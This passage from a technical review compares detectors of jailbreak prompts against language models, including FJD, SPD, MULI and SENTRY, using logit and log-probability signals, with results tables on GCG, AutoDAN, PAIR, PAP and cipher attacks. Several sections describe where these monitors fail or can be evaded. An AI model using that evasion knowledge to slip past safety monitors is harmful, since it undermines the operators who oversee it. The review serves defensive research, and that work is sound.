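| 10, 9, 1 | 1 and 9 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10, 8, 8 | 2 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

At a temperature of 1, the logits 10, 8 and 8 give the higher confidence because their runner-up is further behind. At a temperature of 2, they give the lower confidence because two moderately likely alternatives now take more probability than one close runner-up and one very unlikely token. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.45, which could not happen with only two tokens. At low temperatures, confidence depends mainly on the runner-up, and as the temperature rises it depends increasingly on the rest of the vocabulary.

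According to Chen and colleagues, jailbreaks tend to spread probability more evenly across the alternative tokens than harmless prompts do, so raising the temperature lowers the model's confidence more on jailbreaks. They give one real example from Llama2-7B, with the affirmative instruction already in place. At a temperature of 1, the confidence was 0.9999777 for a harmless prompt and 0.9999807 for an AutoDAN prompt, which is the wrong order for detection because the attack should have the lower confidence. At 1.25, the order was correct, with 0.9998197 for the harmless prompt and 0.9998046 for the AutoDAN prompt. Rounding the probabilities to four decimal places would remove the difference at either temperature.

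FJD adds almost no processing time because the operator can send the user the answer the model generates with the instruction attached, without running the model again. On Llama 2, it increased the time to process a set of harmless prompts from 394 to 396 seconds. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on ten altered copies of each prompt, took 1,568 seconds.

However, adding an instruction to every prompt affects the replies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 9.40 to 19.64. The score on a similar test, Arena-Hard-Auto, fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Chen and colleagues describe this as little impact, but doubling the win rate is a noticeable improvement.

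### A strong signal pointing the wrong way

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on AutoDAN and compared it with first-token confidence measured without the instruction. Both scores in this table use a temperature the researchers fitted to training data. An AUC above 0.5 means that confidence tends to be lower for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

| Model | Confidence without the instruction | FJD |
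|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.708 | 0.895 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.771 | 0.747 |

The AUC of 0.047 on Vicuna-13B is a strong signal in the opposite direction, because the AutoDAN prompt had higher confidence than the harmless one in nearly all pairs. Flagging high confidence instead of low would give an AUC of 0.953, slightly better than FJD's 0.937. The same reversal on Vicuna-7B would give 0.829, compared with FJD's 0.796.

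But the direction depends on the attack as well as the model, so reversing the rule for Vicuna would be a mistake. The next table gives the AUC of confidence without the instruction for six attacks. MAC is a variant of GCG, and AdvPrompter uses one language model to write readable jailbreaks for another.

| Attack | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.994 | 0.030 | 0.520 |
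| MAC | 0.982 | 0.291 | 0.317 |
| AutoDAN | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.047 |
| Cipher | 0.964 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| PAIR | 0.947 | 0.553 | 0.529 |
| AdvPrompter | – | 0.847 | 0.902 |

On Vicuna-13B, a rule that flags high confidence would catch most AutoDAN prompts and miss nearly all AdvPrompter prompts. A rule that flags low confidence would do the opposite. Neither rule would do much better than chance on GCG.

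On Llama2-7B, low confidence indicates an attack in all five cases with a result. Chen and colleagues left out AdvPrompter because it seldom succeeded on the Llama 2 models. The contrast with Vicuna-7B on GCG, 0.994 against 0.030, resembles the contrast between the two attacks in the worked example. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG broke Vicuna-7B on nearly every request but Llama-2-7B-Chat on little more than half. Its suffixes may therefore push Vicuna well past the point where compliance becomes likely and Llama 2 only just past it. Checking this would require looking at which tokens the models were confident about. The harmless prompts also affect whether high or low confidence indicates an attack, since a model with low confidence at the start of its harmless replies will look confident by comparison when attacked.

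### What each adjustment contributes

Chen and colleagues also tested the adjustments separately on AutoDAN:

| Adjustments | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| Temperature scaling only | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.708 |
| Instruction only | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| Both | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. On Vicuna-7B, it raises the AUC from well below 0.5 to well above it, and temperature scaling adds 0.01. The same is true for cipher attacks, except on Llama2-7B, where the two adjustments help about equally.

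Prompt length may partly explain why a short instruction has this effect. AutoDAN prompts can run to several hundred words, and a five-word instruction has less influence in a long prompt whether or not the prompt is an attack. A long harmless prompt might also lose the boost in confidence, so an operator should test FJD on such prompts before using it.

Including an instruction matters more than how it is worded, at least on AutoDAN. Four alternative instructions, including "Let's think step by step", gave AUCs between 0.916 and 0.962 on Llama2-7B. On cipher attacks, the same four gave AUCs between 0.940 and 0.977. It is unclear whether they helped there, because Chen and colleagues list the score without an instruction as 0.96 in one table and 0.93 in another.

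Their explanation of temperature scaling fits only some of their own results. Under that explanation, a temperature above 1 should help, and for FJD the best value on the training data was above 1 on four of the six models. But it was 0.79 on Guanaco-13B and 0.35 on Vicuna-13B, and a temperature of 0.35 sharpens the distribution considerably. On Llama2-13B it was 1.98, near the top of the range they searched (0 to 2), so a higher value might have done better. The exact choice had little effect on Llama2-7B, where fitting the temperature to a single attack gave values from 1.18 to 1.37 and almost the same AUC each time.

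Chen and colleagues also tried averaging the confidence over up to the first ten tokens. This helped in some cases but weakened detection of AutoDAN on all three models they tested.

### Results on GCG

On GCG, Chen and colleagues also compared FJD with a perplexity filter:

| Model | Perplexity filter | Confidence without the instruction | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
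| Llama2-13B | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.986 | 0.030 | 0.725 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.985 | 0.520 | 0.783 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.983 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.978 | 0.632 | 0.712 |

The FJD paper lists as a limitation that FJD does slightly worse than perplexity-based detection on GCG, but this understates the gap on some models. FJD is ahead on both Llama 2 models, but its AUC is lower by 0.03 on Guanaco-7B and by 0.20–0.27 on the other three. On Vicuna-7B, reversing the plain confidence score would have given an AUC of 0.970, so the instruction corrects the signal's direction but weakens it from very strong to moderate.

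FJD separated GCG prompts from harmless ones much more accurately on Llama2-7B than on Vicuna-7B. At the thresholds Chen and colleagues report, it caught 99% of GCG prompts on Llama2-7B and flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B, it caught 62% and flagged 28%. Against AutoDAN on Llama2-7B, it caught 93% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless prompts.

FJD also did fairly well on jailbreaks that transferred from the smaller open models to other targets. Its AUC was 0.877–0.935 on Llama3-8B and 0.943–0.955 on GPT-3.5, where the detector relied on the probabilities the interface returned. In all these tests, the attacks were built only to jailbreak the model, not to evade the detector.

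### Learning the instruction

An operator with access to the model's weights can replace the written instruction with a learned one. This version, FJD-LI, uses a short sequence of embeddings (the vectors that normally represent tokens) that need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors and leaves the model unchanged.

For a harmless prompt, the target distribution gives all the probability to the token the model already ranks as most likely. For a jailbreak, the target is uniform over the vocabulary. Training reduces the KL divergence between the model's first-token distribution and the appropriate target. Chen and colleagues write this divergence with the model's distribution first, which makes it infinite when the target gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under the model. Anyone implementing the method would have to reverse the order or smooth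 the target. With the order reversed, the loss for a harmless prompt is the negative log-probability of the most likely token.

They trained on half of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts and then tested on the remaining ones, as well as on two kinds of attack that were not in the training set:

| Attack | In training | Llama2-7B, FJD → FJD-LI | Vicuna-7B, FJD → FJD-LI | Guanaco-7B, FJD → FJD-LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
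| GCG | yes | 0.999 → 1.000 | 0.725 → 0.989 | 0.952 → 0.990 |
| AutoDAN | yes | 0.958 → 0.970 | 0.796 → 0.997 | 0.895 → 0.982 |
| Cipher | no | 0.990 → 0.994 | 0.863 → 0.931 | 0.830 → 0.883 |
| Handwritten | no | 0.960 → 0.984 | 0.799 → 0.858 | 0.860 → 0.908 |

The learned instruction fixes most of the weakness on GCG and also improves detection of unfamiliar attacks, though by less on Vicuna-7B. It makes FJD less simple, because the operator now needs example attacks and a separate training run for each model. Training also makes the first token more random on prompts that resemble jailbreaks, so a harmless prompt that the detector scores as an attack could get a worse answer.

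### Are harmless prompts really confident?

FJD assumes that a model usually gives a high probability to the first token of its reply to a harmless prompt. A measurement on Llama-3 8B seems to contradict this. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for building and analysing conversational agents, and demonstrates it by reproducing the work of Arditi and colleagues on the refusal direction. The paper averages the probability of each possible first token separately over harmful and harmless requests. The highest average was 0.95 on harmful requests, for "I", but only 0.26 on harmless requests, for "Here".

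However, the two averages can understate the model's confidence in its first token. Suppose a model is certain of its first token on each of four harmless requests, but the token is different each time. No token then has an average probability above 0.25, even though the model's confidence is 1 on every request. The figure of 0.26 is therefore only a lower limit for the average confidence on harmless requests, which could be as high as 1.

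First words probably vary a lot between requests. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, the most common first tokens of Llama-3.1-8B's non-refusal answers to technical questions were "The" at 31.2% and "To" at 28.2%. That variation would keep the average probability of any one token low even if the model gave its first token a high probability every time. The measurement by Burdisso and colleagues is therefore compatible with the assumption behind FJD but doesn't support it.

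The figure for harmful requests is more informative, because the average confidence cannot be lower than the average probability of "I". On Llama-3 8B, confidence on plain harmful requests therefore averaged at least 0.95. A monitor that flags low confidence would let most of these requests through, which does little harm if the model refuses them. A monitor that flags high confidence, as the Vicuna results on AutoDAN would suggest doing, would flag many of them. To see how harmless requests compare, an operator can average the highest first-token probability from each request, instead of averaging each token's probability across requests.

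## Training a classifier on the log-probabilities

First-token confidence fails as a general detector because an attack can raise it on one model and lower it on another. An operator who has examples of attacks on a particular model can instead train a classifier to learn how those attacks change the model's log-probabilities. The training data contains many log-probabilities for each prompt and a label, attack or harmless, and the classifier fits a rule that separates the two groups. Candogan and colleagues built SPD this way to detect jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues had already used a similar approach in MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), which detects toxic prompts.

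### What the less likely tokens add

Confidence describes only the most likely token and ignores how the model divides the rest of the probability. Chen and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts gave Vicuna higher confidence than harmless prompts did, but also that jailbreaks tend to spread probability more evenly over the alternatives. Both can be true of the same prompt, as in this invented pair, where the top 50 tokens hold all the probability:

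| | Most likely token | Second token | Each of the other 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, probability | 0.90 | 0.0999 | 0.000002 |
| Harmless prompt, negative log-probability | 0.11 | 2.30 | 13.1 |
| Attack, probability | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Attack, negative log-probability | 0.05 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

A monitor that flags low confidence would flag the harmless prompt in this pair and miss the attack. But from the third token onwards, the attack's negative log-probabilities are about half as large as the harmless prompt's, and a classifier that receives all 50 values can use that difference. Candogan and colleagues report that attacks also produce smaller negative log-probabilities on real prompts.

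### The 250 features

SPD records the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the reply. If $p_{i(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$, the features are

$$h_{ij} = -\log p_{i(j)}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 5, \quad j = 1, \dots, 50.$$

SPD applies the softmax over the whole vocabulary before selecting the top 50 tokens, so the features also reflect how much probability lies outside those 50. The first of SPD's 250 features, $h_{11}$, is the negative logarithm of first-token confidence, so the classifier's input already includes that confidence on a log scale.

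The features record the probabilities of the top tokens but not which tokens they are. So, like confidence and entropy, SPD doesn't need a list of refusal tokens, but it can't directly check whether the model is refusing.

Candogan and colleagues describe the method as a single forward pass, meaning that the model processes the prompt once and produces one reply. The distribution at the fifth position depends on the first four tokens of that reply, so the model has to generate them before SPD can decide. An operator who wants to block attacks before the user sees any output has to withhold those tokens until then.

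### How the support vector machine separates the prompts

SPD's classifier is a support vector machine (SVM). In its simplest form, an SVM treats each prompt as a point and looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. A flat boundary would not be enough if attacks lay on both sides of the harmless prompts, so SPD uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the boundary curve. The kernel measures the similarity of two feature vectors $x$ and $x'$ as

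$$K(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}.$$

Similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. The SVM scores a new prompt by adding up its similarities to the training prompts:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x).$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless prompt, and training determines the constant $b$ and the weights $\alpha_i$. Most weights are zero when the classes separate well. The training prompts with nonzero weights, which lie near the boundary, are called support vectors. The SVM flags a prompt if its score is positive.

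The worked example in the previous section contained two successful attacks with confidences of 0.45 and 0.97 and a harmless request with a confidence of 0.60. The negative logarithms are 0.80, 0.03 and 0.51, so no single threshold separates the attacks from the harmless request. An SVM with an RBF kernel can separate them using the same feature. The scores below use $\gamma = 10$, $b = 0$, a weight of 1 for each attack and a weight of 2 for the harmless request:

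| | Feature | Similarity to barely successful attack | Similarity to strong attack | Similarity to harmless request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely successful attack | 0.80 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Strongly successful attack | 0.03 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Harmless request | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1 | −1.47 |

Both attacks score above zero and the harmless request scores below it. The refused harmful request from the same example, which had a confidence of 0.95 and a feature value of 0.05, would score about 0.76 because it lies very close to the strong attack. With 250 features the SVM has far more information, but the example shows why its decisions depend on which kinds of prompt were in the training set.

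### Training and test prompts

Candogan and colleagues trained a separate SVM for each model. They generated attacks from two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard to discard every attack that failed. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval and QNLI. For the two main models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, the numbers were as follows:

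| Prompts | Llama 2, training | Llama 2, test | Vicuna, training | Vicuna, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 | 800 | 200 | 300 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| PAIR | – | – | 185 | 150 |
| PAP | – | – | 5 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| QNLI | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

PAIR and PAP are missing for Llama 2 because they rarely succeeded against it.

No prompt appears in both the training and test sets for a model. But Candogan and colleagues split the prompts at random, and the GCG collection has far fewer suffixes than prompts, so the same suffix could appear in both sets, attached to different requests. The same applies to AutoDAN, where they reused 619 prefixes across 1,528 prompts. Detection performance on new suffixes might be somewhat lower than the published figures, and splitting the data by suffix would measure the difference.

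The sets also contain no harmful requests that the model refused, so an operator cannot tell from these tests how often SPD would flag an ordinary refusal. Such a flag would do little harm to the user, but it would add to the alerts that somebody has to review.

### Results

The first four rows below show the share of attacks that SPD detected, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts that it flagged.

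| | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.75% | 99% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 95.75% | – |
| PAIR | – | 79.33% | 85% |
| PAP | – | 84% | – |
| AlpacaEval (false positives) | 0.25% | 12.5% | 2.25% |
| QNLI (false positives) | 0% | 11.65% | 1.9% |

On Llama 2, SPD missed two of the 1,100 attacks and flagged one of the 2,400 harmless prompts. On Vicuna, it caught 94% of all attacks but flagged 283, or 11.8%, of the harmless prompts. That false alarm rate is too high for a monitor that blocks requests automatically.

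The Llama 3 classifier had only 20 GCG and 14 PAIR prompts to train on, and the test set had 50 GCG and 20 PAIR prompts. The 85% for PAIR is therefore 17 prompts out of 20, and one prompt more or fewer would have changed it by five percentage points.

SPD's AUC was almost 1 on Llama 2 and 0.95 on Vicuna. An operator could reduce the false alarms on Vicuna by raising the threshold, but we can't tell from an AUC of 0.95 how many attacks SPD would still catch at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

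Candogan and colleagues also compared SPD with SmoothLLM, which counts refusals among the replies to altered copies of each prompt. In the main comparison on Llama 2, SmoothLLM wrongly flagged 31–58% of AlpacaEval prompts and 69–91% of QNLI prompts, depending on how it altered the text. These rates were high largely because the comparison identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry" in the reply. When they used Llama Guard to judge the replies instead, SmoothLLM raised no false alarms on Llama 2, and its best version caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and 97% of AutoDAN attacks. SPD's remaining advantage on that model is mostly speed, since it took 0.23 seconds per prompt and SmoothLLM with Llama Guard took about 39 seconds.

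On Vicuna, SPD also detected more attacks than SmoothLLM with Llama Guard, catching 95.75% of AutoDAN prompts and 79.33% of PAIR prompts, compared with 6–24% and 29–33%. Unlike SPD, SmoothLLM relies on small alterations to break the attack, and these easily break a GCG string but often leave a readable jailbreak intact.

### How many attacks, positions and tokens SPD needs

Collecting successful attacks is the expensive part of training, so Candogan and colleagues repeated it with fewer of them and kept the harmless prompts the same:

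| Training attacks of each type | Llama 2, detected | Llama 2, false positives | Vicuna, detected | Vicuna, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.55% | 0.29% | 76.34% | 23.08% |
| 5 | 96.55% | 0.13% | 88.00% | 22.38% |
| 10 | 99.64% | 0.08% | 89.37% | 20.83% |
| 50 | 99.64% | 0.08% | 91.66% | 18.08% |
| 200 | 99.82% | 0.08% | 93.72% | 11.79% |

An SVM trained with only two attacks, one GCG and one AutoDAN, detected nearly 97% of the attacks in the Llama 2 test set. The log-probabilities of attacks and harmless prompts must therefore lie far apart on Llama 2. They overlap more on Vicuna, where increasing the training attacks from 10 to 200 of each type raised detection by only four percentage points but nearly halved the false positives. The extra attacks seem to have helped mainly by letting the SVM find the edge of the harmless region more precisely.

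Candogan and colleagues conclude that SPD needs fewer attacks to train on when the model is better aligned. The results on these two models fit that conclusion, but the models also differ in size and in which attacks worked on them. The figures apply only to the kinds of attack in the training set, since SPD detects a very different kind much less reliably.

The choice of 50 tokens and five positions comes from tests on Vicuna. SPD detected considerably fewer attacks with fewer than 20 tokens per position, which is a drawback for operators whose interface returns only the top five tokens. Using more positions, up to about five, raised detection and lowered false positives, but going beyond that made little difference. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

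Candogan and colleagues also tried k-nearest neighbours, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) on the same features. Nearest neighbours and XGBoost caught more attacks than the SVM, but the SVM had the lowest false positive rate. The paper mentions only training and test sets, so these choices may have been based partly on the Vicuna test prompts. If so, the Vicuna results are slightly optimistic.

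### What the classifier responds to

GCG and AutoDAN both push the model towards an opening such as "Sure, here is". SPD's features contain no words, but replies that begin this way might have a recognisable pattern of probabilities, and a detector that relied on it would flag harmless replies with the same opening. To test this, Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna, before each harmless prompt, to start its answer with "Sure, here is", which it did in 96.5% of cases. They then scored these prompts with an SVM trained on attacks and on harmless prompts without the instruction.

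The false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. In the paper's plotted example, the instruction shifted the first token's negative log-probabilities upwards, whereas an attack shifted them downwards. This makes sense, because a model explicitly told to begin with "Sure" gives that word nearly all the probability and every alternative very little. The attacks in the training set evidently affected Vicuna differently, even though many of them were designed to produce the same opening.

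The result resembles the effect of FJD's affirmative instruction, which also raises the model's confidence on harmless prompts. Adding "start with 'Sure, here is'" to every request might reduce false alarms, but this experiment did not include attacked prompts with the instruction, so it doesn't show whether SPD would still detect them. The instruction might also make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

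Candogan and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could detect attacks from the prompt's text alone. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classifying text, on the same Vicuna prompts. It detected 97.33% of GCG attacks and 59.33% of PAIR attacks, but no AutoDAN or PAP attacks. It raised fewer false alarms than SPD, flagging 3.75% of AlpacaEval prompts and no QNLI prompts. They suggest that RoBERTa failed on AutoDAN because those prompts are too long for it to process, and on PAP because the training set had only five examples. SPD caught 84% of PAP prompts with the same five examples. A text classifier that could process longer prompts would be a stronger test of whether the target model's output probabilities add anything.

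The most revealing control replaced SPD's features with the model's hidden state, the vector of activations in the final layer from which the model computes its logits:

| | Vicuna, log-probabilities | Vicuna, hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 99.6% |
| AutoDAN | 95.75% | 100% |
| PAIR | 79.33% | 90.83% |
| PAP | 84% | 64% |
| AlpacaEval (false positives) | 12.5% | 0.25% |
| QNLI (false positives) | 11.65% | 0% |

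On Vicuna, training the classifier on hidden states instead of SPD's 250 numbers removed almost all the false alarms. It detected fewer attacks only on PAP, by five of the 25 test prompts. Vicuna's final layer therefore clearly distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts, and SPD's numbers preserve only part of that distinction. On Llama 2, the two kinds of feature performed about equally well.

The loss may come from the features SPD uses rather than from the output distribution itself. SPD keeps only the largest 50 values at each position and discards which token each value belongs to. The full list of logits can retain nearly everything in the final hidden state, because the model computes the logits by multiplying that state by a fixed matrix. A classifier that sees every token's probability, and which token it belongs to, might therefore recover some of what SPD loses. MULI is such a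 classifier, although Hu and colleagues built it for a different task.

### MULI's route from refusals to the whole vocabulary

Hu and colleagues' starting point was the share of refusals among 100 sampled replies $r_1, \dots, r_{100}$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\text{PoR}(x) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}[r_i \text{ is a refusal}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the reply begins with a typical refusal phrase and 0 if it doesn't. On 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts, this estimate detected half of the toxic prompts at a 10% false positive rate and none at 1%. Llama 2 refused some of the harmless prompts in all 100 samples, so no threshold could exclude them and still catch anything.

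Hu and colleagues also used a substitute that takes less compute, the total probability of the refusal tokens, and it largely agreed with this estimate. When they split the 200 prompts at the median of each measure, with "Sorry" as the only refusal token, 86% of the prompts fell on the same side in both splits. The substitute avoids sampling error, but someone has to choose the right tokens.

MULI lets the training data choose them. It takes the probability $p_j$ of every token in the vocabulary at the first position, more than 30,000 for Llama 2, and converts each into log-odds:

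$$z_j = \ln p_j - \ln(1 - p_j).$$

It then rescales these values to $f_j$, using a mean and standard deviation estimated on the training set, and combines them in a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_j w_j f_j.$$

Training chooses the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(x, y)} \text{BCE}(\text{sigmoid}(\text{score}(x)), y) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability that the prompt is toxic. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$, so it is largest when the classifier gives a high probability to the wrong label. The last term is a lasso penalty, which pushes the weights of uninformative tokens towards zero and makes the method sparse logistic regression.

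The logarithm matters because refusal tokens are often very unlikely when the model answers. Suppose "Cannot" has a probability of 0.0001 after a harmless prompt and 0.002 after a toxic one. The probabilities differ by only 0.0019, but the log-odds are −9.2 and −6.2, a large enough difference for a classifier to use. When Hu and colleagues trained MULI on plain probabilities, it detected 0.28% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate. It detected 42.54% with either log-probabilities or log-odds, and 45.03% with raw logits. A monitor that receives log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary therefore loses little detection performance by not having the logits. The lasso penalty was not essential, since the version without any penalty also detected 45.03%.

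### MULI's results on toxic prompts

Hu and colleagues tested MULI with Llama-2-7B on ToxicChat and on labelled prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They compared it with Meta's LlamaGuard, a separate language model trained to detect unsafe content, and with OpenAI's moderation service as it stood in 2024. The table gives the share of toxic prompts detected at two false positive rates.

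| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS, 1% | LMSYS, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.22% | 42.54% | 88.65% | 66.85% |
| LlamaGuard | 49.72% | 5.25% | 67.52% | 7.29% |
| OpenAI moderation | 38.95% | 6.08% | 81.59% | 63.74% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 33.98% | 8.29% | 43.66% | 2.00% |

MULI, which learns from the whole vocabulary, caught 154 of the 362 toxic prompts in ToxicChat at a 0.1% false positive rate. At the same rate, the logit of the single token "Cannot" caught 30 and LlamaGuard caught 19.

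A false positive rate of 0.1% on ToxicChat allows only four or five false alarms, so the labels of a few ambiguous prompts can greatly change the detection rate. The harmless prompts with the highest MULI scores included requests for risqué messages, which another person might have labelled differently. MULI also had the advantage of training on ToxicChat prompts. When Hu and colleagues trained it on LMSYS prompts instead, its detection rate on ToxicChat at 0.1% false positives fell to 33.43%, still well ahead of the two moderation systems. When they trained it on ToxicChat and tested it on LMSYS, it detected 31.31%, less than half the rate of OpenAI's service.

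Like SPD, MULI needs few training examples. Trained on nine harmless prompts and one toxic prompt, it detected 13.81% of toxic prompts on ToxicChat at a 0.1% false positive rate.

The learned weights partly support the idea that MULI measures an inclination to refuse. After training on ToxicChat, "Unable" and "Cannot" were among the 1% of tokens with the highest weights, so a higher probability for either raised the predicted toxicity. "Sorry" had a weight close to zero after training on ToxicChat but was in the top 3% after training on LMSYS. A single token's weight is a poor guide to its importance, because the probabilities of refusal tokens tend to rise together and a lasso penalty often keeps one of several similar features and drops the rest.

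Hu and colleagues also found a clear correlation between MULI's accuracy on a model and the strength of that model's safety training, measured by how well it resists handwritten jailbreaks. But MULI worked to some extent even on GPT-2, an early model that had no training to refuse. On ToxicChat, it detected 40.88% of toxic prompts at a 1% false positive rate and 9.39% at 0.1%, slightly more at both rates than OpenAI's moderation service. Part of the signal must therefore come from the prompt's subject matter, which affects the likely next words in any language model.

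That part might survive an adversarial suffix, since the harmful request is still in the prompt even if the suffix suppresses the refusal tokens. But Hu and colleagues did not test MULI on adversarial attacks, and some of the toxic prompts it missed were inconspicuous jailbreak attempts. Its results apply to toxic requests in ordinary traffic, so an operator who wants to detect suffix attacks would first have to retrain it on examples of them and test it again.

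### Related tests of both approaches

*The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to that experiment, but with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers trained logistic regression on the logits of all possible first tokens. Their attacks paired a harmful question with an image showing the harmful activity as a picture and as text. On two versions of the open model LLaVA, the classifier separated attacks from safe questions with an AUC of 0.95–0.98. Like adversarial suffixes, these attacks were meant to get round the model's safety training, but they did not use optimised suffixes.

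Some of SPD's accuracy may come from differences between its harmless prompts and its attacks that have nothing to do with jailbreaking. The harmless prompts are short questions and everyday instructions, while the attacks contain long role-playing scenarios or strings of noise. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with their own data. They first tried ordinary safe questions from other benchmarks, but these differed so much from the attacks that the task became far too easy. They then generated 1,800 safe questions in the same format as the attacks. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and does not generate answers, could still tell the two apart very well, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of bias in the data. Harmless requests with a random suffix or a long fictional framing would make a harder test for SPD.

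The same study found that logits at later positions carried less information than those at the first, and that the first token's logits did at least as well as hidden states. This supports the possibility that SPD is weak on Vicuna because it keeps only the distribution's 50 largest values, although the study used different models and attacks.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared SPD with their own detector in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Their detector needs no training and tracks the entropy of the model's predictions through the prompt. They used the F1 score, which combines detected attacks, missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. On attacks against Llama-2-7B, SPD scored 0.78 and their detector 0.82, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.05 between test runs. On the attack data released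 by Candogan and colleagues, SPD scored 0.90 and their detector 0.98.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues present this as a supporting comparison rather than a direct contest, but SPD's scores are well below the 0.99 that Candogan and colleagues reported for it on Llama 2. The type of attack may explain part of the drop. The main benchmark in the 2026 paper uses the same prompts for six models, so it probably includes attacks that Llama 2 refuses, whereas Candogan and colleagues trained and tested SPD only on attacks that worked. F1 also depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. An operator would learn more from running SPD on a mixture of successful attacks, failed attacks and harmless traffic, and measuring the detection rate for each kind of attack at a fixed false positive rate.

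## Scoring the whole reply, or asking the model to grade the prompt

FJD and MULI use the probabilities of the reply's first token, and SPD uses those of the first five. SENTRY scores a longer stretch of the reply and gives more weight to the words that matter most to its meaning. SelfGrader instead asks the model to rate how harmful the prompt is and uses the probabilities of the possible ratings. Unlike SPD, SENTRY and SelfGrader don't train a classifier on examples of attacks.

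### How TokenSAR weights each token

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, built SENTRY around TokenSAR, a score other researchers designed to spot false answers to questions. They expected a model to give its tokens high probabilities when it answers a harmless request or refuses a harmful one, since training covers both cases. They expected lower probabilities in replies to successful jailbreaks, which training hardly covers.

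TokenSAR first measures how much each token matters. If $s$ is a sentence of the reply and $s_{-i}$ is the same sentence without token $i$, the token's relevance is

$$R_i = 1 - |g(s, s_{-i})|,$$

where $g$ measures how similar the two versions are in meaning. The score is then

$$\text{TokenSAR} = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j} \left(-\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token it generated. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average and a longer reply doesn't automatically score higher.

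Suppose the reply is "Mix the flour", with these invented probabilities and similarities:

| | Mix | the | flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.69 | 0.11 | 1.61 |
| Similarity without the token | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

The TokenSAR score is 1.18, compared with an unweighted average of 0.80. If "the" had a probability of 0.20 and "flour" had 0.90, the unweighted average would still be 0.80, but TokenSAR would fall to 0.40.

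SENTRY averages what Rubenbauer and colleagues call entropy, but this quantity is the negative log-probability of the generated token. Because SENTRY uses greedy decoding, its score is a weighted average of the negative logarithm of the model's confidence over several positions. The formula allows the score to rise under attack on some models and fall on others, as first-token confidence does.

### SENTRY's pipeline and threshold

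SENTRY flags a prompt if the TokenSAR score of a single ten-token reply exceeds a threshold, so it needs no repeated sampling. To compute each token's relevance, it compares the averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words' meanings) of the reply with and without that token. This takes less computation than using the language model that originally judged similarity, and it separated attacks from other prompts more clearly.

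Rubenbauer and colleagues first used 250 tokens of each reply. Cutting this to ten hardly changed the scores on Llama-3-8B. The typical attack's score went from 0.45 to 0.44, and the typical harmless prompt's from 0.13 to 0.15. They stopped at ten because they labelled replies by searching for refusal phrases, which failed on shorter replies, but the score might work with fewer tokens.

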